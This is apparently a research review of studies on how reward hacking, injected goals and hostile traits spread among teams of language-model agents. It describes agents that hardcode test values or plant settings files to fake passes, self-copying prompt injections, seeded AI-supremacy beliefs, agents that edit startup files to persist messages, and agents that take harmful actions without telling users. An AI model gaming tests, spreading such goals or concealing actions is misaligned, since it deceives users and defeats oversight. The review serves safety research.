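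A group can get stuck only if its leaning is weak compared with the majority's pull. Training that gives a model a firm position raises h and makes the group less likely to get stuck, as with renewable energy. The risk is greatest for opinions on which the model is nearly neutral, and developers may not mind which side a group takes on many of these. Conformity would threaten alignment in the ordinary sense only if it overcame something the model holds firmly, such as a refusal to help with a crime, and none of the 100 pairs tests that. The agents also only name an opinion, which is a step short of adopting a goal and acting on it.

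Quadir's claim that "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal" the problem is also too broad. Flint and colleagues predicted their groups' behaviour from one model's recorded responses to every possible memory, and De Marzo and colleagues did so from how often an agent picked each opinion at different levels of support. A developer could make both measurements with a single agent and invented peers. These experiments do show that it is inadequate to test an agent only when it has no peers in its context. Groups that mix different models, or whose agents write freely to each other, may be harder to predict in this way.

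An Anthropic study of "AI organizations", teams of agents that work towards a common goal, found that they reached less ethical but more effective solutions. This gives some support to the worry that agents trained to behave well individually may behave worse together. It doesn't show that conformity is the cause, since splitting a task could have the same effect if no agent sees enough of it to notice what is wrong.

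## How cheating spreads through teams of coding agents

The agents in the population experiments only had to name an opinion. Coding agents write programs, so researchers can check whether the code works and whether the agent broke a rule to make it pass. Vaid used coding tasks to study reward hacking in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and committed in writing to the design and analysis of each experiment before running it.

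### A test that correct code fails

Vaid's problems come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a set of programming tasks that no agent can pass honestly. In Vaid's version, one expected value in the test file is wrong, so correct code always fails that test. The instructions forbid agents from changing or bypassing the tests, or writing special cases for the test inputs. An agent that can't complete the task as specified should write ABORT and explain why.

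Teams could open a shared record of submissions, in which an automatic check labelled each one "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. As a result, the check accepted cheats and rejected correct code.

A program flagged code that likely contained a cheat, and language models that didn't know the experimental condition read the code to confirm it. Code that named a specific test input counted as cheating, but a general formula that happened to fit every test did not.

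The first 14 experiments, with 16,129 of the agents, used only OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Rates from Vaid's experiments are for luna unless another model is named.

### One cheat is enough

Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. This gap probably overstates contagion. The figures appear to come from live teams in which everyone worked on the same problem, and a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will tempt its teammates too. If every problem were equally tempting, the first-round cheating rate of 33% would mean that only about one in 600 teams of 16 had no cheating in that round. Agents that saw only honest work were therefore probably working on less tempting problems.

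Vaid avoided this difficulty by planting the record, so that the number of accepted cheats an agent saw, from zero to three, did not depend on its problem. Seeing one cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. For gpt-4.1 the rate rose from 9% to 86%, and for gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%. With three cheats, the rates were 100%, 94% and 68%, respectively. Accepted cheats also increased cheating in every other OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two small open models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

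Most of Vaid's experiments used planted cheats, so they show what happens after a first cheat but not how often one occurs. The live teams did cheat on their own, but mainly because of the sentence in their instructions about passing code being accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

Cheating could spread even when only a minority of teammates cheated. In one condition, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a record of unlabelled work by six teammates, only one of whom had cheated. A lone dissenter rarely had that much influence in the quiz experiments. But coding agents have more than a teammate's opinion to go on, because they can run the teammate's code and see it pass the test that every honest solution fails.

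Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating spreads. Each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In every network, one agent was planted to always cheat and 64 to always submit honest code. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. The agents in each network were copies of one model, so there was little reason for cheaters to cluster unless they influenced each other.

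On one problem, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings. Each network included a planted cheater, but only about six of the 191 live agents, or 3%, could see the planted cheat, so it can't account for all of the initial 11%. Some of the others may have cheated because they saw honest work fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none when the record was empty. Whether cheating spreads at all can depend on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on another one, despite the planted cheater.

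### Permission or method

Other agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take it as a sign that nobody enforces the rule, or because it shows them how to pass a task they would otherwise fail.

The table combines results from three experiments. The "acceptance sentence" is the statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

| Signs of acceptance | Cheated with no cheat in view | Cheated with a teammate's cheat in view |
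|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 64% |
| Acceptance sentence | 44% | 88% |
| Acceptance sentence and "accepted" label | not applicable | 96% |

These comparisons are rough, because the 44% comes from agents working alone and the experiments didn't all use the same problems. Still, permission to cheat and a method for doing it both seem to matter. With no cheat in view, the acceptance sentence raised the cheating rate from 6% to 44%, and this can't be due to a method because the sentence contains no code. A teammate's cheat, without any sign of acceptance, raised the rate from 6% to 64%.

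An unlabelled cheat could still suggest that cheating is normal, because it shows that a teammate broke the rule. To remove the teammate's influence, Vaid gave agents that worked alone a working cheat as an anonymous snippet. Cheating rose only from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60, and presenting the snippet as a teammate's accepted work made no difference. The snippet's wording may have limited its effect. In another experiment, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents, but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters.

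Agents also copied cheats when no teammate was involved. When agents were told that an accepted cheat was their own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 used it again, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on social influence. Agents tend to reuse accepted code they find in their context, whoever wrote it.

Rejecting a cheat should remove the permission to use it while still showing agents the method. When Vaid changed only the label, agents copied less, but most still copied a cheat labelled "rejected". They had reason to doubt the label, since they could run the visible tests and see the code pass. Vaid then had a second agent review the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 workers that saw the results, 59 (34%) still cheated, compared with 6% of agents that saw neither a cheat nor any sign that cheating was accepted. Seeing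 the method therefore seems to matter even after a competent reviewer has rejected the cheat.

A third possibility is that agents treat acceptance as evidence that the test is right. Vaid tested this by adding a note to the accepted record saying that the visible test was known to be faulty. Copying fell from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1, from 61% to 32% for gpt-5.6-terra and from 95% to 81% for luna. Some agents may therefore have believed that the user wanted the odd value, though the note could also have reminded them of the rule. Telling gpt-4.1 agents that the record was only for information reduced copying slightly, from 86% to 80%.

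"Permission" also covers two ideas, that cheating is allowed and that it is rewarded. The acceptance sentence describes how the check works, so an agent could conclude that only passing code will earn credit and still recognise that the rule forbids cheating. Agents often cited the acceptance as a reason in their written reasoning, but Vaid gives more weight to the label experiments because models' stated reasons can omit what influenced them.

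Vaid also used a probe to look for a representation of permission to cheat inside Llama 3.1 8B. The probe takes the model's average internal activity on prompts saying that cheating is permitted and subtracts its average on prompts without that message. The difference gives a direction, and a new prompt is scored by where the model's activity falls along it, with 0 set to working alone and 1 to being told that cheating is permitted. Prompts with an accepted cheat scored 0.49. Prompts with the same cheat but no labels scored 0.35, so about 70% of the shift occurred without any label.

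The 95% confidence intervals for the two scores overlap, at 0.36 to 0.61 and 0.22 to 0.47. The probe may also respond to any text about gaming tests, which both a permission statement and a cheat contain. A prompt in which a teammate cheats and gets punished would help show whether the probe detects permission or only the topic. For now, the acceptance sentence is better evidence for permission than the probe.

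### Carrying the cheat to a new problem

Vaid also gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. The second problem needed a different special case, so the agents couldn't reuse the code they had seen.

However, the agents still had the first problem in their context, including their own solution to it. Most agents that saw an accepted cheat used one themselves, so on the second problem they may have been following their own example rather than their teammate's. This is plausible because some agents reused what they took to be their own earlier cheat. An experimenter could separate the two influences by showing agents a cheat but replacing their own first solution with an honest one.

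The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with rates of 39% and 32%. With 168 agents per condition, that gap could be due to chance. The notes mostly did not preserve the bad habit, though memory files can in principle, perhaps because they left out the cheat or the fact that it had been accepted. The result may not hold for systems that pass on full transcripts or finished code.

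### A teammate's word without the code

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) studied what happens when agents hear about a cheat but don't see its code. They formed 420 teams, each with three copies of one of seven models and a scripted fourth agent. Every agent had a different programming task with a faulty fifth test. After the three copies had run their tests, the scripted agent did one of three things. It posted that it had hardcoded the expected value and that "everyone does it", posted that it had left the test failing and explained why, or posted nothing.

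Overall, 62.9% of agents cheated when the scripted agent was silent, 66.2% when it admitted cheating and 55.7% when it reported the faulty test. The rates varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time when the scripted agent was silent, 98% when it admitted cheating and 45% when it reported the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did.

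The honest teammate's effect on DeepSeek is good evidence that norms matter, because the teammate's message contained no cheating method. The message may have shown the agents that leaving a test failing was acceptable on this team. It also described a concrete alternative to cheating, so norms don't account for the whole effect.

Cheating was so common with a silent teammate because the instructions already encouraged it. They forbade changing the test file but didn't mention special cases, and they stated that the task "is accepted when all tests in test_solution.py pass". That is close to the acceptance sentence that led Vaid's agents to cheat with an empty record. The instructions also told each agent that three earlier attempts had failed and that the team lead had criticised them. A cheating teammate could therefore add little encouragement.

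Timing also mattered, because a warning or a good example can't influence an agent that has already finished. In 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed the faulty test the first time it ran the tests, before the scripted agent had posted anything. Its agents submitted as soon as their tests passed and never read the message. The agents in *Truthgate* also often cheated in their first version of the code.

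Agents also copied the teammate's excuse. Among those that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal practice after the teammate's admission, compared with 3.4% when the teammate said nothing. One DeepSeek agent told the user that it was "following the team's established practice", although only one teammate had said anything like that.

An agent that repeats another agent's excuse may not have cheated because of it. Among Moonshot's Kimi K3 agents that cheated, the share that gave this excuse rose from 8% to 20% after the admission, but the model's cheating rate fell slightly, from 83% to 77%. At least some of the agents that borrowed the excuse would probably have cheated anyway.

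All of these tasks involve a faulty test. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, studied a different kind of rule by having twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases, but these charged nearly twice as much as the others. To break the rule, an agent only had to recommend a cheaper supplier.

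When the regulation was weakly enforced, news that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically significant in only two models, Nemotron 3 Super (41 percentage points) and Grok (28 points).

What happens to a peer can therefore change whether an agent follows a rule, even when the agent learns no new technique. But whether a peer is fined or goes unpunished is also evidence about the likely penalty, so an agent that weighs penalties against benefits would react to it regardless of what its peers consider acceptable. Vaid's "accepted" label is ambiguous in the same way.

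### Cheats learned in training

Vaid's agents ran on standard models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) instead trained small open models to cheat, then gave the code those models wrote to other agents as reference material. The training rewarded code that passed a check, which the code itself could manipulate. One trained model learned to add a settings file that made the test program report failures as passes. Another learned to make the test program exit early and report success.

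The reference code came from other tasks, so the agents reading it could copy the trick but not the answer. The table shows how often some of them cheated in their first submission after seeing code from the model that added settings files.

| Model reading the code | After 3 examples | After 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 17% |
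| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | under 1% |

In Vaid's tests, the OpenAI models copied readily and the one Claude model never did. In this study, an older Claude model copied far more than GPT-5.5. Model generation may explain some of the difference, since Claude Opus 5 copied much less than Opus 4.7, and Vaid tested the still newer Opus 5.5. The kind of cheat matters too. A model might include a settings file without recognising it as a cheat, because it looks like an ordinary part of a test setup. The early exit is harder to mistake for useful code, and Opus 4.7 copied it only 15% to 19% of the time.

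Feedback from the tests also changed which model had the higher cheating rate. Hu and colleagues let agents try again after a failed first attempt and showed them the error report. GPT-5.5 then cheated in 15% of these cases after three examples and 25% after ten, compared with 27% and 18% for Opus 4.7. These rates leave out every task an agent passed at the first attempt, including those Opus 4.7 passed by cheating, so they don't show that the two models are equally inclined to cheat. But an agent that has seen its first attempt fail is closer to Vaid's situation, and GPT-5.5's cheating rate was no longer near zero in those cases.

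A model that rarely copies a cheat from code may still cheat when it is given a plan. Llama 3.3 70B almost never used a cheat it saw in code. When the cheating model wrote Llama a plan instead, Llama cheated on 16% of problems with one attempt, and on 41% when the planner could revise the plan after failures. With an honest planner, it never cheated. Perhaps Llama didn't understand the trick from the code but could follow a description of it. A plan is also more like an instruction than an example is.

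Hu and colleagues also examined how a cheat can persist after its source has gone. They set up chains in which each new agent read passing code from the agent before it. They calculate whether a rare cheat becomes more common from one agent to the next:

growth factor = kθ / u

Each agent reads k examples of passing code. It cheats with probability θ if exactly one example is a cheat, and its code passes with probability u if none are. If a small share x of the passing code contains a cheat, an agent has a chance of about kx of seeing one, so about kxθ of all attempts end in a new cheat. Only passing code goes to the next agent. Nearly all of that code is honest, so it makes up about a share u of all attempts, and the new share of cheats in it is about kxθ/u.

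Suppose agents read five examples and cheat 10% of the time after seeing one cheat. If they can solve 80% of the tasks honestly, the growth factor is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, and the cheat dies out. If they can solve only 30%, the factor is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, and the cheat spreads. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but hard tasks leave less honest code to dilute the cheats.

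This matches what happened in the chains. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheats persisted in several chains, and in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents the early-exit trick became more common, as did comments justifying it. These comments also became more persuasive, which can happen without any agent intending it, because a comment that convinces the next agent is more likely to be passed on. The estimated growth factor for these Gemini agents was above 1 when the code they read contained such comments.

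A cheating agent can gain influence even if no other agent copies it. In another test by Hu and colleagues, a managing agent assigned each task to one of four coders based on their past code and pass records. Several managing models chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of that coder's model. In a team with a shared record, this would also expose the other agents to more examples of cheating.

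*When Verification Becomes a Training Signal* (Muralimohan and colleagues, 2026) also examines how reward hacking passes between agents. According to Vaid, Muralimohan and colleagues first induced one agent to cheat, as Hu and colleagues did. Such studies show how cheating spreads once one agent already does it, whereas Vaid's studies show that standard models can pick up cheating without special training.

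### Agents that report a cheat

Agents that resist a cheat don't necessarily stop others from copying it. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, the two Claude models mentioned the scripted agent's cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports to the user, compared with at most 20% for the other models. But only two agents, both Claude Opus, replied to the scripted agent in the team chat and urged it to tell its own user about the cheat.

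A report to the user may lead someone to fix the test or remove the bad code, but other agents won't see it while they work. A chat message reaches them directly, and in Vaid's experiments honest warnings in the chat reduced cheating. An agent that reports only to its user can therefore be honest without discouraging other agents from cheating.

Warning the team about a cheat may not be enough either. In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri and colleagues, 2026), some agents reported a cheat to the whole group. Vaid notes that they had no tools to stop it from spreading, and suggests that such warnings come too late once the system has accepted the cheat.

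Agents may also cheat less if they have a proper way to report problems. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) found that reporting tools, combined with a policy against reward hacking, reduced cheating and helped uncover faulty test equipment.

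## How goals pass from agent to agent

An agent that copies a cheat is still working on its assigned task, though dishonestly, but one that adopts another agent's goal may abandon the task. It may keep looking for ways to pursue that goal long after the message that introduced it. Goals are also harder to detect than cheats, because a program can search code for a special case but not for an objective.

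### What counts as taking up a goal

Goal contagion requires the exposed agent to act on an objective, not just repeat words about it. To show contagion, researchers also need to compare exposed agents with unexposed ones, because models drift towards some subjects on their own.

Suppose a coding agent reads a teammate's slogan calling for the protection of whales. It copies the slogan into its notes, then spends the rest of the session writing tests, as its user asked. Another agent reads the notes and copies the slogan too. This is not goal contagion, because neither agent has done anything to protect whales. It would be goal contagion if one of them began analysing shipping noise without being told to, and looked for other data when its first source was unavailable.

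Researchers can't observe an agent's goals directly, and the usual signs of a goal can all mislead. An agent's private notes are fairly good evidence because it isn't writing them for a teammate, but it may just be recording what a colleague told it. Its answers to probing questions may only summarise files it has just read. If it drops its assigned task, it may be confused. If it tries to recruit others, it may be following an instruction in a message it received. These signs are more convincing together, especially if the agent pursues the goal in a way nobody suggested.

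A single action is also weak evidence of an agent's goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent in a simple grid game. The agent always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door, but it also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. The proposed explanation is that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer could easily mistake that habit for a goal of collecting keys.

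### Text that copies itself

The forerunner of this research was a security attack. A prompt injection is text, for example in an email or web page, that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that such text could also make GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents repeat it to the next agent, so that it spread like a computer virus. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, injections that didn't copy themselves often failed to spread beyond the second agent.

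Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Starting from one agent, the text reached everyone in the smallest town in about 5 turns and everyone in the largest in about 11. The number of affected agents grew logistically, rising quickly and then levelling off as fewer unaffected agents remained. The text spread this way only when it also raised its own ranking in the agents' memory system, and otherwise it soon died out. Its spread therefore depended heavily on whether the software kept returning it to the agents' contexts, which has little to do with whether they found it convincing.

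If one agent persuades another to adopt a goal, the second agent should be able to state the goal in its own words and answer objections to it. Persuasion should also depend on how much the second agent trusts the sender. Copying text requires neither these abilities nor trust, but the text can stop working if an agent rewords it. Persuasion and copying often occur together, since an agent may accept a message because it is persuasive and then copy it exactly because it contains an instruction to do so.

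### A team with one seeded agent

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied goals that spread mainly by persuasion. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on, and they call those agents infected.

In the first experiment, six agents shared a workspace. Five had ordinary instructions and took coding tasks from a queue. The sixth was told to hold a belief and spread it, and could only send direct messages. After up to 30 turns, the five ordinary agents were warned that their context was about to disappear and given a last chance to write down what was important to them. A language model then scored their private memory files from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection.

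The researchers tried two other measures first. Scores based on whole transcripts were unreliable because agents sometimes went along with a belief in their messages without adopting it. Probing questions at the end confused some models.

Two of the beliefs, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two were that AI should dominate humans and that one country should dominate the world. The scoring rules for whales were strict: an agent that only relayed the appeal got a 1, and to get a 3 it had to advocate independently, for example by proposing conservation measures or building a tool. The slogan-copying agent described earlier would not have counted. For AI supremacy, however, an agent could get a 3 just for writing statements that promoted it, so those infection rates may include agents that only repeated words.

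The harmless beliefs spread in almost every model. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The researchers had chosen the harmful messages for their effect on Gemini, so this comparison exaggerates the differences between models if other messages would have worked better on the resistant ones.

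Some of the notes on AI welfare might have appeared even without a seeded agent. When the same researchers let six agents post freely on a small private network, the agents tended to post about consciousness and the continuity of digital minds. The experiment still needs a baseline from teams with no seeded agent.

Far fewer agents took up the belief when the seeded agent could message only one teammate, which could then message the rest, than in fully connected teams. The belief usually didn't spread beyond that teammate. In the fully connected teams, much of the spread came directly from the seeded agent, so those results mostly show how much one persistent agent can influence its teammates.

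One team of Claude Haiku agents started a project to translate whale calls. They wrote code, exchanged technical plans and intended to contact whale researchers, although they had no access to email. This looks much more like pursuing a goal than repeating a slogan, but the seeded agent had given a teammate a whale-related task, so some of the agents may just have been doing assigned work. The plan to contact researchers is better evidence that they had adopted the goal, if they came up with it themselves.

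In a Gemini team seeded with the idea of AI supremacy, agents stopped their coding tasks, wrote manifestos and edited a startup file so that the text would reappear. Such attempts to preserve or spread the message were fairly common across the 20 runs, but agents sent commands to outside systems in only one run. Agents often discussed converting or excluding teammates that had not joined, and sometimes agents that began with ordinary instructions started these discussions.

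### Chains of agents that forget

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested whether a message could survive when agents forget each meeting. Two agents with separate computers exchanged messages for up to ten turns each. The program then wiped their contexts, leaving only their files. If the second agent's files contained the message and were likely to make the agent pass it on, that agent met a new partner. The program added one file to the agent's standing instructions at the start of every session.

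Most of these tests used requests for a specific action, from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. Infection rates dipped after the first meeting, then stayed roughly constant. Most infected agents (88%) stored the message in the special instruction file, and these infected their next partner in 55% of meetings. Agents that stored it in an ordinary file infected their next partner in only 17% of meetings, usually because they didn't try to pass it on. Infected agents were therefore only weakly committed to the request unless the program showed them the message again.

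Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the messages even when its own instructions contained them, and warned its partner instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although neither had adopted AI supremacy in the team experiment. Perhaps these two models detect an openly harmful ideology more easily than a harmful action.

Agents with no defined role were more likely to become infected. Agents with coding tasks spread the messages less, mainly because the work distracted them. One coding agent decided to keep the advertisement in its files, then went on with its job and asked its new partner about the next feature of a book-tracking app. Agents were more suspicious of messages from a social network. A short warning in their instructions stopped the spread.

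### How many meetings a goal needs

A simple rule gives the point at which a message starts to spread. Suppose that an infected agent meets m uninfected agents and infects each with probability p. It then infects mp of them on average, so the number of new infections grows from one generation to the next if

mp > 1, or m > 1/p

If one meeting in six leads to an infection, each infected agent needs more than six meetings on average for the message to keep spreading. With ten meetings, each agent infects an average of 1.7 others, and the fifth generation contains about 13 agents. With five, each generation is smaller than the last on average, and the message reaches an average of only six agents in total, including the first. Even with ten meetings each, the message would die out about 28% of the time because the first few agents would, by chance, infect too few others.

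In the chain experiment, agents would need two meetings each if the message was in their instruction file and six if it was in an ordinary file. These low figures come from favourable conditions, since the researchers had selected messages that spread well and the agents usually had little to do but talk.

The rule also assumes that an agent keeps meeting new partners, but an agent in a team of six has only five possible partners. More seriously, the rule treats each meeting as a separate chance of infection. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured how likely an agent is to adopt a claim when different numbers of peers endorse it. The probability follows an S-curve, so one peer may have almost no effect while several together are persuasive.

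Suppose that one peer persuades an agent 2% of the time, but three peers together persuade it 60% of the time. The simple rule would require more than 50 meetings, even though three peers who agree would usually be enough. Claims therefore spread more easily in close-knit groups, where an agent is more likely to hear the same claim from several contacts. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that claims spread further on clustered networks than on random ones. A consensus was also much harder to remove than to establish, as in De Marzo's groups that stayed stuck on an opinion. Believing a claim is less demanding than pursuing a goal, so the effect of additional peers could be different for goals.

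### How the message changes

A message can keep spreading after it has lost its original goal. In some chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as infected if its files contained anything it was likely to pass on, whether or not the original ideology was still there. They measured the ideology separately by asking the agent questions that would bring it out. For example, if an agent had been exposed to the message about AI welfare, they asked it for advice on shutting down some old AI agents.

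Some messages kept most of their ideology through ten meetings, or hops, while others lost it but spread just as well. For example, a message about American dominance became a remark that the agents depended on their computers' processors and operating system. Another about AI rights lost its position on rights and became a promise to treat the next agent as real.

Agents reworded messages in ways other agents were likely to accept. They also tended to keep their existing instructions, so the ideology blended with ordinary advice about being helpful. Messages that agents copied word for word kept their content better, which is one reason persuasion and plain copying are hard to separate in these experiments.

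The original goal therefore has a higher threshold for spreading than the message does. Suppose an infected agent has a 1/6 chance of infecting each agent it meets, and the goal survives 80% of these transfers. If each infected agent meets seven others, it infects an average of 7/6, or about 1.17, of them, so the message spreads. But an agent with the original goal passes it on to an average of only 0.8 × 7/6, or about 0.93, so the goal dies out. Of the agents infected at the tenth hop, only about 11% would still have the original goal.

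Changes to a message can also help it spread. In chains of 20 hops, two of the four action messages changed into versions that spread better than the originals. Similarly, the comments justifying cheats in Hu's coding chains became more persuasive. The 20-hop chains were artificial, because the researchers removed every file except the one holding the agent's instructions.

### Drift in competitive games

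Agents may also become more hostile without anyone asking them to adopt a goal. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), three agents played five-round games in which each could cooperate with the others or exploit them. The agents talked before each decision, and they answered yes-or-no questionnaires on 12 traits before and after each game.

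One player had default instructions, which described it only as competitive. In some games, both of its opponents had these instructions too. In others, one opponent was told to be honest and considerate, and the other to win by any means. The table shows the percentage-point change in the default player's agreement with Machiavellian statements.

| Model | Both opponents default | One considerate, one malicious |
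|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14 | +25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 | −8 |

The DeepSeek player became more Machiavellian even without a malicious opponent, so the competition itself accounts for part of its change. Switching to a malicious opponent added 11 points for DeepSeek and 30 for Llama, but had almost no effect on the other two models.

Chang and colleagues call this misalignment contagion, but copying is only one explanation for the extra drift. A malicious opponent presumably betrays its partners more often, and a player that loses points this way has reason to become less trusting. To distinguish copying from lost trust, an experimenter could have players lose as many points to an opponent that apologised for its mistakes.

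The players answered the second questionnaire with the game still in their contexts, so they may only have been continuing the competitive scenario. The results don't show that they would pursue hostile goals in their next task.

### Goals inherited from earlier work

An agent can inherit a goal from a record of earlier actions, even if nobody tries to persuade it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit. Concerned parties sent messages urging the agents to put the environment first. GPT-4o-mini gradually gave in over 30 steps, while seven newer models kept to the profit goal.

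The newer models then took over with GPT-4o-mini's 30 steps in their contexts. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued its drift, although they had resisted the same pressure when working alone. Reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to pursuing profit. In a variant where the assigned goal changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 did so reliably. When the researchers repeated the takeover test with agents ranking hospital patients, nearly all the models recovered.

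Not all of this drift involves a new goal. In the longest version of the variant, many models invested new money in profitable companies but failed to sell the environmental shares they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required agents to use the whole budget. Keeping the shares could equally be a failure to finish correcting a predecessor's work.

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) studied goals that pass through memory notes. The first agent's instructions gave it a misaligned goal, but it lacked the tools or opportunity to act on it. A second agent then received the first agent's notes, along with neutral instructions and an unrelated task. Das and colleagues counted a success only if the first agent had written down the goal and the second then took a specific harmful or unwanted action.

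In one scenario, the agents worked at a bank's fraud desk. A customer's file contained good evidence that an unusual payment was part of a move abroad, and the rules called for an investigation. After inheriting notes from a misaligned predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro froze the innocent customer's account in 7 of 8 runs. It never froze the account when its predecessor had neutral instructions too.

Across 20 scenarios and ten models, the second agent took the unwanted action in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal. When the instructions described only the first agent's values and beliefs, the second agent took the action in 18% of runs, ranging from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It never took the action in the neutral control. More harmful goals were less likely to succeed, as in the mind virus experiments.

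For every model and scenario, the researchers searched for a description of values that produced the intended action, rejecting any that stated the goal or told the agent to write it down. The 18% therefore does not measure how often an agent with slightly unusual values would behave this way. The experiment shows that a goal can pass between agents without anyone stating it in the first agent's instructions, but not how common this is in normal use.

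Inherited goals could also last a long time. Das and colleagues inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents, during which other agents could add notes but not delete any. In five of the eight cases where memory grew substantially, the last agent still took the action almost every time. The three most harmful goals faded, and in one of these cases an intermediate agent added a warning that the earlier note was malicious, which later agents also inherited.

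A model that rarely starts such a chain may still continue one. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol took the unwanted action in 2 of 8 runs when it inherited its own notes, but in all 8 when it inherited notes written by Gemini 3.6 Flash. When a chain failed, it was usually because the first note did not carry the goal. Testing a model only with its own notes would therefore miss that it can continue a chain another model started.

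### Holding a goal or playing a role

Some of the infected agents seem to have been playing a character, which language models do readily. The messages in the mind virus experiments were full of science-fiction themes, and so were many of the notes agents wrote after reading them. Removing those themes generally made the harmful messages less effective, but some messages spread well without them.

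Papadopoulos and colleagues also measured how two models' internal activity differed between themed messages and plain ones that promoted the same beliefs. The difference resembled the models' representations of characters such as an oracle. Because the beliefs were the same in both sets, the comparison can reveal a role that accompanies the goal, but not whether the agent has the goal itself.

A role and a goal should lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. An agent playing a role has no reason to continue once the role-play ends, whereas an agent with a goal should wait for an opportunity and try another method if one is blocked. Das's second agents attempted the unwanted action in 72% of runs when they had the opportunity, and in 32% when they had no opportunity or the action would have served no purpose. They took some account of circumstances, but the 32% looks more like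 following a fixed instruction than pursuing a goal.

In 53% of successful runs, the second agent didn't tell the user about the action. It might have been concealing the action deliberately, or it might have treated the action as too routine to mention.

Whether an agent has a goal, plays a role or simply trusts an inherited note makes no difference to harm that has already happened. When an agent in another of Das's scenarios deleted the only copy of a team's operating instructions, the loss was the same regardless of why it did so. The distinction matters more for future harm, because an agent that pursues a goal may do things nobody has anticipated, while one that only follows a note is limited to what the note describes.

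Das's first agents did show this kind of flexibility, writing the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions when the researchers took away their memory tool. But those agents had misaligned instructions from the start. A stricter test of goal contagion would be to block the action described in the notes and see whether the second agent finds another way to achieve the same result.

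## Dispositions passed on through unrelated text

A model can also pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to that trait. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained other copies of the model on those lists, and the copies began to name owls as their favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning.

### Training on lists of numbers

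Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a "teacher" model to love something, then had it continue 30,000 number sequences. A program discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers, and 10,000 of the rest were used to train a "student", which started as a copy of the same model without the instruction. A control student trained on number lists from a copy that never had the instruction, so the students differed only in the trait of the model that wrote their data.

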